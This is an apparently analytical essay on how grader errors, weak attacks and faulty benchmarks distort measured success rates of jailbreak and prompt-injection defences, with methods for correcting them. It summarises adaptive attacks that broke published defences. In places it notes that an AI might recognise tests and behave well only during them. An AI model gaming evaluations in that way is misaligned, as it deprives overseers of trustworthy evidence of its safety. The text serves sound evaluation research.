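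Weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, whereas false positives over many attempts can make a good defence look broken.

Suppose a single attempt truly succeeds 10% of the time without a defence and 0.1% of the time with it. The grader has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. The single-attempt formula gives the chance m that the grader marks one attempt as a success, and the chance that it counts the goal as achieved is then 1 − (1 − m)^K. If all goals are equally hard and the attempts and errors are independent, the rates are:

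| Attempts per goal | True rate, no defence | Measured rate, no defence | True rate, with defence | Measured rate, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 99% | 5% | 42% |
| 392 | 100% | 100% | 32% | 99% |

With 392 attempts, the defence still prevents two thirds of the attacks from ever succeeding, but the measured rates make it look almost useless. With 50 attempts, it prevents about 95% of the successes but appears to prevent little more than half. A developer who saw only the measured rates might drop a defence that works.

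One of Beyer and colleagues' experiments shows that many attempts don't necessarily produce many false successes. They sent 100 unmodified harmful requests, 1,000 times each, to a version of Llama 3 protected by Circuit Breakers. At their most random setting, StrongREJECT marked at least one response as harmful for 13 of the requests. With an FPR of 1% and independent errors, it would have recorded a false success on practically all 100. The grader raised no false alarms in the 87,000 responses to the other 87 requests, so its FPR on the responses this model usually gives when an attack fails must have been very low.

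The same model also resisted most attacks by Beyer and colleagues. GCG's measured success rate rose from 3% with one attempt to 12% with 50, and correcting for false positives lowered the 12% only to 11%. Most of that rise was probably real, and a test with one attempt per request would have missed it.

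## What happens when the attack is weak and the grader unreliable

A test can combine a weak attack with a faulty grader, and the resulting error isn't simply the sum of the two. Suppose a determined attacker could beat a defence 90% of the time. The testers' attack is much weaker and truly succeeds on 4.5% of requests, and their grader has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 2%. The grader catches half of the real successes, which make up 2.25% of all responses, and wrongly flags 2% of the failures, another 1.91%. The measured attack success rate is about 4.2%. Replacing the attack, the grader or both would give these results:

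| | Faulty grader | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Strongest attack | 45% | 90% |

Improving the grader alone changes the measured rate by a third of a percentage point, while improving the attack alone raises it by 41 points, to half the true rate. The other 45 points appear only when the testers improve both.

With the weak attack, the grader's total is about right because there are few successes for it to miss, and its false alarms nearly cancel the ones it does miss. Yet almost half of the successes it reports are false. With the strongest attack, there are hardly any failures to mistake for successes, so false alarms no longer offset the missed successes, which lower the result by 45 points. Testers who checked only the total on the weak attack would greatly underestimate the grader's error on the strongest one.

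Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities must be comparable, which depends on the threat model, and the measurements must be valid, which depends partly on the grader. A perfect grader would help meet only the second condition. In the example, it would give an accurate success rate for an attack weaker than one a determined attacker would use.

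### Errors that offset each other

When an attack is weak, a grader with many false positives can bring the measured success rate closer to the defence's worst-case rate. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that the pattern-matching graders supplied with most attack-testing programs have a TPR of about 90% and an FPR of about 30% on modern models. Suppose a defence has a worst-case attack success rate of 90%, but the attack used to test it succeeds only 5% of the time. With such a grader, the measured rate would be 33% (4.5% from true positives and 28.5% from false positives). A perfect grader would give 5%, much further from 90%.

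The 33% is closer only by luck, since only about one in seven of the successes it includes is real. The same grader would report 30% for a defence that no attack could break, so a perfect defence and one that fails against a determined attacker would get nearly the same score in this test.

Improving the attack can also worsen the estimate. If the worst-case rate were 20%, the measured 33% would already be too high, and switching to the strongest attack would raise it to 42%. So if fixing one part of a test changes the measured rate, that change doesn't show whether the estimate has improved.

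*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes both faults in an unnamed test of prompt injection. The testing program inserted the attacker's text only when a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. As a result, 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent, which saw default content instead. The program also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, for any purpose. Users' ordinary tasks often needed the same tools, so an agent that ignored the attack and queried a database as the user asked could count as compromised.

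The program had reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for the model Llama 3.1 8B. After Shaw repaired the delivery and the scoring, the rate was 0 of 43, although the model had opened the material containing the injected text in 41 cases. The old program had saved only totals, so nobody can tell how much of the 62.8% came from each fault. Shaw isolated the scoring fault on 258 new runs. There were 56 successes (21.7%) under the old rule and 3 (1.2%) under a rule that also checked what the agent did with the tool.

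Shaw warns that the 0% doesn't mean the model is safe, because the test used a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to the system. Even for attacks of this kind, 0 of 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The repaired test matches the case in the table above with a weak attack and a perfect grader, so its result may be far below the worst case.

Some newer tests distinguish attacks that failed from attacks that never reached the agent. *MetaPI* (2026) reports one success rate over all planned attacks and another that excludes those confirmed not to have reached the agent. In the suite that Shaw audited, four attacks were delivered. If those four alone had succeeded, the first rate would have been 9% and the second 100%.

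### A simple defence with near-perfect scores

*Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) starts from a defence that did suspiciously well. The defence places two prompted language models between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer edits what the agent sends to a tool, removing private information the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like an injected instruction.

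With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer alone cut the attack success rate from 58% to 0% on AgentDojo and from 56% to 0% on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers had added attacks. In the paper's summary, the researchers claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, although 16% of attacks still succeeded on one, Agent Security Bench (ASB). A simple instruction to a language model might be an excellent defence, or the benchmarks might be too easy, so the researchers examined the benchmarks too.

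AgentDojo had faults in how it measured performance on ordinary tasks. Some injected texts replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could finish the task even if it ignored the attack. One check required a colleague to have received exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary but also sent the attacker's link failed the ordinary task. Repairing such faults raised the share of ordinary tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack from 61% to 72%, but hardly changed the attack success rate.

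The fault in ASB affected attack success directly. An agent in ASB plans its work in steps and picks tools for each. The benchmark then added the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent had picked it, and counted any use of it as a successful attack. The researchers removed this forced addition and let the agent choose from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's. The attack success rates before and after the repairs were:

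| Benchmark and agent | No defence, original → repaired | Sanitizer, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ASB, GPT-4o | 67.5% → 9.3% | 16.3% → 2.6% |
| ASB, Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% → 52.9% | 9.4% → 7.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.2% → 34.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

For GPT-4o, the repair cut the Sanitizer's apparent benefit on ASB from 51 percentage points to 7, but the proportional reduction in successful attacks barely changed, from 76% to 72%. A company that wanted to know how many attacks the Sanitizer would stop would therefore get very different answers from the original and repaired versions, even though the proportions are similar.

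Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that most of ASB's measured attack success came from the benchmark overriding the agent's choices. That fits the results for GPT-4o but not for Llama 3.3 70B, whose attack success rate fell by only ten points. They mention elsewhere that Llama tended to call every available tool at every step, which may explain the difference. Their headline comparison also slightly overstates the fall. It gives the original rate without a defence as 73.6%, but the detailed results show 67.5%, and 73.6% is the rate with one of ASB's own defences.

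Benchmarks for agents can instead understate how often attacks succeed. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of the five benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on strict matching of text, tool calls or final states. An attack that achieves its purpose in a slightly different form then counts as a failure.

The researchers also found the attacks weak, because many relied on fixed formatting that a language model easily recognises. On InjecAgent, another of the four benchmarks, the "enhanced" attacks succeeded less often than the basic ones against GPT-4o (3.8% versus 8.3%), apparently because they were so blatant. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the enhanced attacks succeeded more often (93% versus 69%).

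The researchers tested the defences harder by using up to three stages of attack on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one had failed. The first stage used an existing attack, the second used a set of less recognisable texts, and the third used an attacking model that knew about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds. The attack success rate against PromptArmor, a published defence that detects and removes injections, rose from 8% at the first stage to 75.5% after all three. Against the Sanitizer, it rose from 0% to 30%. Some of each rise may come from the extra attempts, since a scenario counted as a success if any stage worked.

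The researchers describe the successes against the Sanitizer as limited, and it did hold up much better than PromptArmor, but a 30% failure rate under the stronger attacks is far from perfect security. They had also measured how well the Sanitizer recognised injections, and found that it missed only 0.47% and raised no false alarms. Those figures are therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands an attacker who adapts.

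On AgentDojo, repairing the metrics left the Sanitizer's attack success rate at zero, and only stronger attacks exposed the defence's weakness. On ASB, the researchers repaired the scoring but did not run the stronger attacks, so the Sanitizer's 2.6% there is a more accurate measure of how often weak attacks succeeded. They advise against using ASB or InjecAgent figures in future security evaluations.

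### How far a near-zero result should raise belief in a defence

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a defence works if ineffective defences rarely pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 defences work and that working defences pass 90% of the time, so 18 of them pass. If ineffective defences pass 70% of the time, 56 of the other 80 also pass, and a defence that passes has a 24% chance of working, up from 20% before the test. If ineffective defences pass 5% of the time, four of the 80 pass, and a defence that passes has an 82% chance of working.

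It is plausible that ineffective defences would pass 70% of the time. In the example that opened this section, suppose the testers send 100 requests and pass any defence with five or fewer measured successes. The defence with a worst-case rate of 90% would pass about 70% of the time with a perfect grader and 76% of the time with the faulty one. If the testers used the strongest attack, the defence would almost never pass, even with the faulty grader.

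A larger test with the weak attack would make things worse. With 10,000 requests and the same 5% pass mark, the ineffective defence would pass more than 99% of the time, because its expected score is below the mark and random variation is less likely to push it above. If working defences also nearly always pass, a pass leaves the chance that a defence works at about 20%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning more generally. The strength of a test's evidence depends on how well the test separates safe systems from unsafe ones, not on how often its attacks succeed. Suppose, again hypothetically, that an attack campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that a system is unsafe ninefold. If the campaign instead breaks safe systems 85% of the time, its failure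 cuts the odds by only a third. If it breaks both kinds equally often, its failure provides no evidence.

A clean result can be strong evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research laboratory, compares the hypothesis that a model produces harm at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, and its rates cover only the harm that the grader detects. A grader that misses half the harmful responses halves the detected rate, so testers need about twice as many prompts for the same evidence.

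*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) questions an argument that infers an AI is safe from clean test results. The argument starts with even odds that the AI is malicious, and assumes that a malicious one would misbehave on 1% of inputs, independently each time. About 1,000 clean tests would then bring the odds of malice below 1 in 20,000. If the grader recognised only half of the misbehaviour, the same tests would bring the odds to about 1 in 150. If the AI could recognise the tests and behave well during them, passing would be almost no evidence of safety, however good the grader.

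### Choosing and tuning defences by a faulty score

Developers usually test several defences and keep the one with the lowest measured rate of successful attacks, which favours defences that measurement error has helped. Suppose 20 defences all let through 30% of attacks. If a developer tests each with 100 requests and a perfect grader, chance alone will give the best of them a measured rate of about 21%.

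How much of the winner's lead is real depends on how much the defences differ. Let s be the standard deviation of the defences' true rates and e that of the measurement errors. If both are roughly normal and independent of each other, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

s² / (s² + e²).

When the true rates and the errors vary equally, half of the lead is real. When the true rates vary by 2 percentage points and the errors by 6, only a tenth of it is real. A company can still use a noisy score to choose among products that differ greatly, but the score becomes unreliable when the products are similar.

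Testing the defences again on new requests will remove the part of the lead that came from chance, but not the part that came from differential error, where the grader misclassifies one defence's responses more often than another's. Suppose all the defences let through 40% of attacks and the grader has no false positives, but the share of successful attacks it catches ranges from 90% on one defence to 50% on another because the defences make the model write differently. The measured attack success rates will then range from 36% to 20%, and the company will pick the defence whose failures the grader misses most often. Repeating the test with the same grader would lead to the same choice.

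Tuning a defence against the grader should produce a larger error than choosing among finished ones, though this rests on an argument, not an experiment. Developers keep an adjustment if it lowers the measured rate. The rate may fall because the model gives fewer harmful answers or because the grader misses more of them, and the developers can't tell which from the score. Suppose the true rate is 60%, the TPR 80% and the FPR 10%, so the measured rate is 52%. Ten adjustments that each lower the TPR by five points and change nothing else will bring the measured rate down to 22%. Tuning can keep adding errors in this way, while a company choosing among finished defences is limited to the errors that already exist. Something similar happened on the attacker's side in the StruQ experiments described earlier, where the attacking model learned to raise its score without a meaningful success.

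Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured how much an evaluator could improve a defence's results on ASB without changing the defence. The order in which ASB lists an agent's tools depends on the hash seed, a number that Python normally draws at random. A defence that repeats the user's request lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 4.5 percentage points with one seed and 1.8 points with another. Two undefended runs that differed only in the seed were up to 5 points apart. Sorting the tools in one direction instead of the other raised the rate by up to 19 points on some agents, because ASB's naming scheme then put the attacker's tools first. The researchers tried only a sample of such settings, so an evaluator who searched for favourable ones could get a more flattering result.

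Their audit also suggests that tuning on this score would encourage developers to make the agent do less, because ASB counts inaction as a failed attack. Where they could confidently attribute a fall in attack success to a defence, between 35% and 69% of the stopped attacks ended with the agent using no tool. In some runs the server rejected every request, and ASB reported an attack success rate of 0%.

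Developers are also more likely to discover a false alarm than a false pass. When a test reports many successful attacks, developers can read through them and check whether they are real. *Agentic Security* describes a manual review of a large batch of reported jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. If a test reports almost no successes, developers have almost nothing to check and little reason to look further.

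Suppose ineffective defences pass 70% of the time in the same example of 100 hypothetical defences, and developers re-examine every defence that fails and correctly reinstate those that work. They recover the two working defences that failed, but the 56 ineffective defences that passed stay in use. Of the 76 defences then accepted, 20 work.

### Wedd's argument that grader errors cascade

In the self-published paper *The Epistemic Crisis in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wedd argues that grader errors spread and grow. In his account, a misjudged response makes the attack success rate wrong, which misleads people who choose, train or regulate models. Attackers may also target the grader, and developers may train models that satisfy it without being safe. For example, if a grader mistakes long disclaimers for refusals, a model trained against it will learn to write disclaimers and may still comply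 with harmful requests.

Wedd concludes that open graders systematically misclassify unambiguous responses, but his controlled test supports a much weaker claim. He gave seven graders 20 responses whose correct labels were obvious, ten plain refusals and ten plainly harmful answers. Of the 140 verdicts, 136 were right. All four errors came from one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which in one case rated a harmful script as only partly compliant because of caveats that the script didn't contain.

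The test doesn't show that the other six graders are reliable either. A grader with a false positive rate of 25% would have about a 6% chance of getting ten refusals right in a row, so ten correct verdicts rule out only very bad graders. Obvious cases are also a poor test of how graders judge partial and hedged answers, on which they usually disagree.

Wedd's stronger evidence comes from his project's everyday work. On less obvious responses, the best pair of graders agreed only 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.32. At least one of them was therefore often wrong, but we can't tell which from these figures. In one batch, 53% of the records were technical failures that the grading had counted as refusals, much like the rejected requests that Bounite and Iklassov found in ASB.

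The project, Failure-First, also audited a very small model it had been using as a grader and found that the model was right on 3 of 20 responses. By then, according to Failure-First's account, the errors had affected a paper's claims and some of the project's decisions. The errors did cascade, but within a single project and from a grader much weaker than those most researchers use. Shaw documents another case, in which the audited program had recorded a 100% rate of wrongly rejected tasks for the model Gemma 4 12B, and a report had attributed this to an inability to use tools. The model passed all ten of Shaw's simple tool-use tasks, and the actual cause was a simulated environment that lacked the files the original tasks needed.

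These cases support the claim that measurement errors can pass into published conclusions and decisions. Wedd offers no direct evidence that attackers have begun to target graders or that training against biased graders has produced models that only appear safe, and he describes both as theoretical risks.

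## How to validate a grader and correct its errors

Shaw and Failure-First both discovered grading faults after the results had entered reports or decisions. Researchers can find such faults earlier by having people label some of the test responses and comparing those labels with the grader's verdicts. The comparison gives the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), which researchers can use to correct the measured attack success rate. However, labels from a badly drawn sample can make the corrected rate less accurate than the original.

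### Writing the criterion and choosing the responses

Validation starts with a written success criterion, which both the labellers and the grader should apply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises against using one definition for every type of harm. Instructions for a dangerous task may be harmful only if they are correct and usable, whereas a harassing message may do harm simply by existing.

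*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate criterion for each attack. It tests a defence for agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A malicious skill might lead an agent to open private files while it edits a document. Each of the 206 attacks comes with a description of the unsafe behaviour and observable signs that it occurred, and the grader looks for these signs in the record of the run. A human labeller can look for the same signs, which is easier than deciding whether a whole run was "unsafe".

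The researchers then draw responses from the defended and undefended systems and from every attack. They need to include responses that the grader marked as failures, because reading only the reported successes measures the grader's precision but not how many successes it missed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a researcher agreed closely with the Qwen3 grader on the cases it had counted as successes. This is some evidence that the grader raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how often the grader misses a successful attack.

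Misses are hard to find when a defence works well. If people read 100 randomly chosen "failures" and find no hidden success, up to about 3% of all the "failures" could still be successes. If the measured attack success rate is 2%, the true rate could then be as high as about 5%. The true positive rate (TPR) is even harder to estimate. Estimating a TPR of 90% to within six percentage points takes about 100 true successes, and if 1% of attacks succeed, people would have to read about 10,000 random responses to find that many.

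*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that a grader validated on single responses may do worse when a test allows several attempts and uses the grader's scores to select the best one. For such tests, labellers should also take a sample of goals and read enough of the attempts at each to decide whether any succeeded.

### Blind labels and disagreement between people

Labellers should not know which system produced a response or how the grader labelled it, because someone who expects a defence to work may judge a borderline answer more leniently. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule. The paper tests a defence that shifts a model's internal activity towards refusal while the model answers spoken requests. Annotators labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the model's name, the grader's label or whether the defence was on. Blinding can't be complete,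 since the wording of a response may reveal that the defence was on, but it removes the most direct source of bias.

At least two people should label some of the same responses separately before discussing them. Suppose two labellers are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and agree on 90% of responses. Each is then wrong on about 5% of responses, so even a perfect grader would appear wrong on about 5% of them when checked against either labeller. Lin and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed, so some of the 46 errors they attribute to the grader may be human errors.

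People disagree for several reasons, which need different remedies. A second reading will usually fix a slip. If the criterion is unclear, the researchers have to rewrite it and have the affected responses relabelled. If the labellers lack technical knowledge, a specialist has to decide. But specialists disagree too, as FAR.AI's did about chemistry and explosives. A majority vote among them would hide real uncertainty about what counts as harm.

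In such cases researchers can report the result under both readings. Suppose two experts read 100 responses from a defended system. They agree that the attack succeeded in 8 and failed in 84, and they disagree on the other 8, so the attack's success rate is between 8% and 16%. If the range for the undefended system is 50% to 60%, the defence helped on either reading. If it is 10% to 18%, the experts' disagreement of 8 percentage points is four times the apparent benefit of 2 points.

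Human errors, like a grader's, set a minimum on the measured attack success rate. A labeller who wrongly marks 2% of failures as successes would report about 20 false successes among 1,000 responses, even if only 10 attacks had succeeded. A second person should therefore reread every apparent success, which takes little time when a strong defence leaves few of them.

### What accuracy and kappa leave out

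The SARSteer audit produced these counts:

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

If an unsafe response counts as a successful attack, the grader's TPR is 183 of 186, or 98.4%, and its FPR is 43 of 314, or 13.7%. Lin and colleagues give the false negative rate as 3 out of 500, but only 186 responses were unsafe, so the rate is 3 out of 186, or 1.6%.

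The grader agreed with people on 454 of the 500 responses, or 90.8%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

People marked 37.2% of the responses as unsafe and the grader marked 45.2%. If their choices had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on 51.2% of the responses. They actually agreed on 90.8%, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.81.

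Kappa depends on how many attacks succeed as well as on the grader's error rates. The next table keeps the TPR and FPR from the audit and changes only the true success rate:

| True success rate | Agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2% | 91% | 0.81 | 81% |
| 5% | 87% | 0.38 | 27% |
| 1% | 86% | 0.11 | 7% |

A kappa of 0.81 from a mixed sample is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the successes a grader reports against a strong defence. The agreement figure is an even worse guide, because it hardly changes while precision falls sharply.

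Kappa, like accuracy, doesn't show whether a grader's errors are misses or false alarms. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared four graders with their own labels before using one to test combinations of defences. The HarmBench classifier did best, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.80 on responses from defended systems, but they do not give its TPR or FPR. If half of those responses were truly successful attacks, a grader that only missed successes (TPR 80%, FPR zero) and one that only raised false alarms (TPR 100%, FPR 20%) would both get these figures. If a later test then measured an attack success rate of 20%, the true rate would be 25% with the first grader and zero with the second.

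The same classifier was less accurate on undefended systems, with an accuracy of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.64, but the sampling probably explains part of the gap. Luo and Han drew 50 responses from each of ten experiments: three with defended models, three with undefended models, and four chosen because the automated labels looked questionable. The published accuracies fit a split of 150 defended and 350 undefended responses, so all four questionable experiments seem to have been counted as undefended. If the classifier graded 90% of the responses from the three ordinary undefended experiments correctly, it would have graded 76% of those from the questionable ones correctly, and the defence would have made no difference to its accuracy.

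Comparing overall success rates is no better as a check. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that a grader and its human reference can report the same rate while disagreeing about individual responses. The disagreements can also cancel out between conditions. Suppose the true rate is 40% without a defence and 30% with it, and the grader reports 45% and 25%. If the two groups are the same size, the grader and the human labels both give 35% overall, but the grader makes the defence's benefit look twice as large as it is. Researchers therefore need to report the TPR and FPR for each condition, along with the counts behind them.

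### Correcting the measured rate

With both error rates in hand, researchers can work back from the measured rate to the true one. The earlier formula for the expected measured rate can be rearranged as

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a,

where a is the true attack success rate. Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the invented company, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, it corrects a measured 58% to 48/80, or 60%, and a measured 18% to 8/80, or 10%, which are the true rates.

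The correction works only if the error rates are measured on the system being corrected. In an earlier example, a useless defence made the model hedge its answers, which lowered the grader's TPR from 80% to 50% and the measured rate from 52% to 34%. With the defended system's own error rates, the correction gives 24/40, or 60%, which shows that the defence did nothing. With the undefended system's error rates, it gives 24/70, or 34%, and the defence appears to have stopped almost half the attacks.

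With the error rates from the SARSteer audit, a measured rate of 18% becomes (18 − 13.7) / (98.4 − 13.7), or about 5%. This figure is uncertain because the error rates are estimates. An approximate 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to 15% if the 18% comes from 100 responses, and from zero to 10% if it comes from 1,000. Even an unlimited number of automatically graded responses would leave an interval from about 1% to 9%, because the false positive rate was estimated from only 314 human-labelled safe responses. A paper will overstate the precision of its corrected rate if its error bars cover only the sampling error in the attack test.

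The corrected rate becomes more uncertain as the grader gets worse, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR. A grader that is right 55% of the time on a balanced sample has a TPR 10 percentage points above its FPR, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. No correction can give a useful estimate if the grader's verdicts are nearly unrelated to the human labels.

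### Why the sampling method changes the answer

The correction from 18% to 5% also assumes that the audit sampled responses without regard to the grader's verdict. Lin and colleagues say they sampled responses from five models, with and without the defence, and added responses from two attacks on one of the models. Their results suggest that flagged responses were over-represented. The grader had flagged 45% of the audited responses, but the measured attack success rate averages about 24% across models and conditions on the requests for which they report results for all five models. The audit may have drawn unevenly from the models or included responses to other sets of requests, which could account for some of the difference.

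If the researchers did choose responses partly by verdict, the FPR of 13.7% is too high for ordinary use, because extra flagged responses bring extra false alarms with them. The precision would still be sound, as would the share of "safe" verdicts that were wrong. The right calculation would then be

a = precision × measured rate + share of missed successes among "safe" verdicts × (1 − measured rate).

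In the audit, 183 of the 226 flagged responses were unsafe, as were 3 of the 274 that the grader had passed. Applying those proportions to a measured rate of 18% gives a corrected rate of about 15.5%. The same 500 labels can give a corrected rate of 5% or 15.5%, depending on how the researchers drew the sample. If 15.5% is right, correcting the rate to 5% leaves a much larger error than not correcting it at all.

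Other results from the same paper show that the 13.7% FPR cannot apply everywhere. On one set of 520 harmful requests, the grader marked 15 responses from the undefended model Qwen2-Audio as successful attacks, a rate of 2.9%. Even if all 15 were false alarms, the FPR there would be only about 3%. Correcting this result with an FPR of 13.7% would give a negative attack success rate. A corrected rate well below zero is a warning that the error rates came from a different mix of responses.

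### Whether over-reporting harm understates a defence's benefit

In an audit, Lin and colleagues' grader made 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. They therefore treat the measured attack success rates as upper bounds and argue that the grader's errors can only lead them to underestimate the benefit of their defence, SARSteer.

The claim that measured attack success rates are upper bounds is mostly right. With the audit's error rates, the expected measured rate exceeds the true rate unless more than about 89% of attacks succeed. But a defence's benefit is the difference between two rates, and the difference between two upper bounds can be larger than the true difference. The measured fall is 85% of the true fall if the grader's error rates are the same with and without the defence, but it can exceed the true fall if the defence reduces the grader's false alarms.

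Suppose the true rate is 30% and the grader's TPR is 98%, both with and without a defence, but its FPR falls from 20% to 5% when the defence is on. The measured rate then falls from 43% to 33%. The grader over-reports harm in both conditions, but by less when the defence is on, so a defence that has no effect appears to work.

SARSteer may itself change how often the grader raises false alarms. All 43 false alarms were responses that opened with a clear refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. Lin and colleagues say the topic triggered these false alarms. SARSteer pushes models towards refusing. If it makes them refuse briefly, it will remove these false alarms and the measured benefit will be too large. If it replaces harmful answers with refusals followed by an explanation, it will add false alarms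 and the measured benefit will be too small. We can't tell from the pooled table which happened.

This matters more when the measured fall in attack success is small. On Voxtral-Mini, SARSteer reduced the measured attack success rate from 34% to 30%. A drop in the FPR from 13.7% to about 8% could produce that whole difference with no change in the model's safety. On Qwen2-Audio, the measured rate fell from 51.6% to 10.8%. False alarms could explain that fall only if the FPR had dropped by more than 40 percentage points, so the defence almost certainly helped there. Lin and colleagues could check both cases without new labelling by splitting their table according to whether the defence was on.

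### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Researchers can also correct a measured rate without estimating the TPR and FPR at all. They grade every response automatically, have people label a random sample of the same responses, and use the sample to find out how far the grader is off on average:

estimated true rate = grader's rate on all responses + (human rate − grader's rate) in the labelled sample.

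Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general form of this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It works whatever errors the grader makes, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample from the system under test. To measure a defence's benefit, researchers apply the method separately to the defended and undefended systems and take the difference between the two estimates. A grader that behaves differently on the two systems can widen the confidence interval but doesn't bias the result.

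Suppose the company's grader marks 18% of 10,000 responses from the filtered model as successful, and people label 500 of the 10,000. In that sample, 9% of the responses are false alarms and 1% are missed successes, so the grader's rate is 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 18% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

This is correct, but using the grader has not made it more precise. The human labels alone would give 10% with a 95% margin of 2.6 points either way, while the combined estimate has a margin of 2.7. The grader's labels differ from the human labels on 10% of responses, which is as many as there are true successes, so the correction is as noisy as the human labels themselves.

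A tuned version avoids this by giving the grader partial weight:

estimated true rate = human rate in the sample + w × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in the sample).

With w = 1 this is the same as the first formula, and with w = 0 it ignores the grader. Researchers choose w from the labelled data to make the margin as small as possible. In the example the best value is about 0.49. The table compares this with two other uses of 500 human labels:

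| Use of 500 human labels | 95% margin around 10% |
|---|---|
| Random sample, grader ignored | ±2.6 points |
| Random sample, grader at full weight | ±2.7 points |
| Random sample, grader at tuned weight | ±2.1 points |
| 250 flagged and 250 unflagged responses, reweighted | ±1.6 points |

Even with unlimited automatic grading, the tuned version reduces the number of random human labels needed for a given margin of error by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. For the company's grader on the filtered model, this limit is 39%.

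An automatic grader saves less human labour as the defence improves, because false alarms make up a larger share of the successes it reports. With the true and false positive rates from the SARSteer audit, the largest possible saving is 68% when 37% of attacks succeed, 23% when 5% succeed and 6% when 1% succeed.

Sampling by verdict does better in this example. People read 250 responses that the grader flagged and 250 that it didn't, and the researchers weight each group by its share of all the responses, using the precision formula above. A random sample would need about 1,300 labels to match the result. The best split depends on the grader, so a small pilot helps researchers choose it. Researchers can legitimately over-represent flagged responses for this reason, provided that they record how they did it and apply the weights.

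### The cost of labelling and when to repeat it

If a response takes three minutes to read and two people read each one, labelling 500 responses takes 50 hours. Testing five attacks on both a defended and an undefended system gives ten combinations, and labelling 500 responses from each would take 500 hours. Technical subjects also need specialist labellers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends protecting labellers from unnecessary exposure to harmful material, which is another reason to label no more responses than the question requires.

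A plan that needs fewer labels is to label enough responses to estimate each system's overall rate accurately, while checking that every attack is represented. Small samples from individual attacks will reveal only large faults. With 50 failed attacks and an FPR of 10%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. That is enough to detect that a grader misreads half of the responses to one attack, but not to correct that attack's rate precisely.

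Researchers have to repeat the validation when they change the grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used StrongREJECT's written instructions with a different language model, Qwen3-30B, and warns that the accuracy checks on the original grader do not establish the accuracy of this one. JailMeter's lower score in Mu's comparison, where it ran on another model, also suggests that a grader's accuracy can change with the model.

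A side experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how differently models can apply the same instructions. Three models rated the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rewording the answers in a fearful tone, which was meant to preserve their content, lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with Llama 2, 0.86 with Vicuna and 1.95 with Qwen3-8B. The models rated quality, not harm, so the results don't give error rates for a safety grader. They do suggest an easy way to test one by changing the style of some labelled responses and checking whether its verdicts change.

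The code that turns a model's ratings into a verdict is also part of the grader. StrongREJECT's published method rescales two ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale before averaging them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* counts an average above 0.5 as a success. The equation in the thesis behind that paper omits the rescaling, and the paper acknowledges that the code still needs checking. Without rescaling, every answer that isn't a refusal would average at least 1 and count as a successful attack. The reported averages all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that the code did rescale the ratings.

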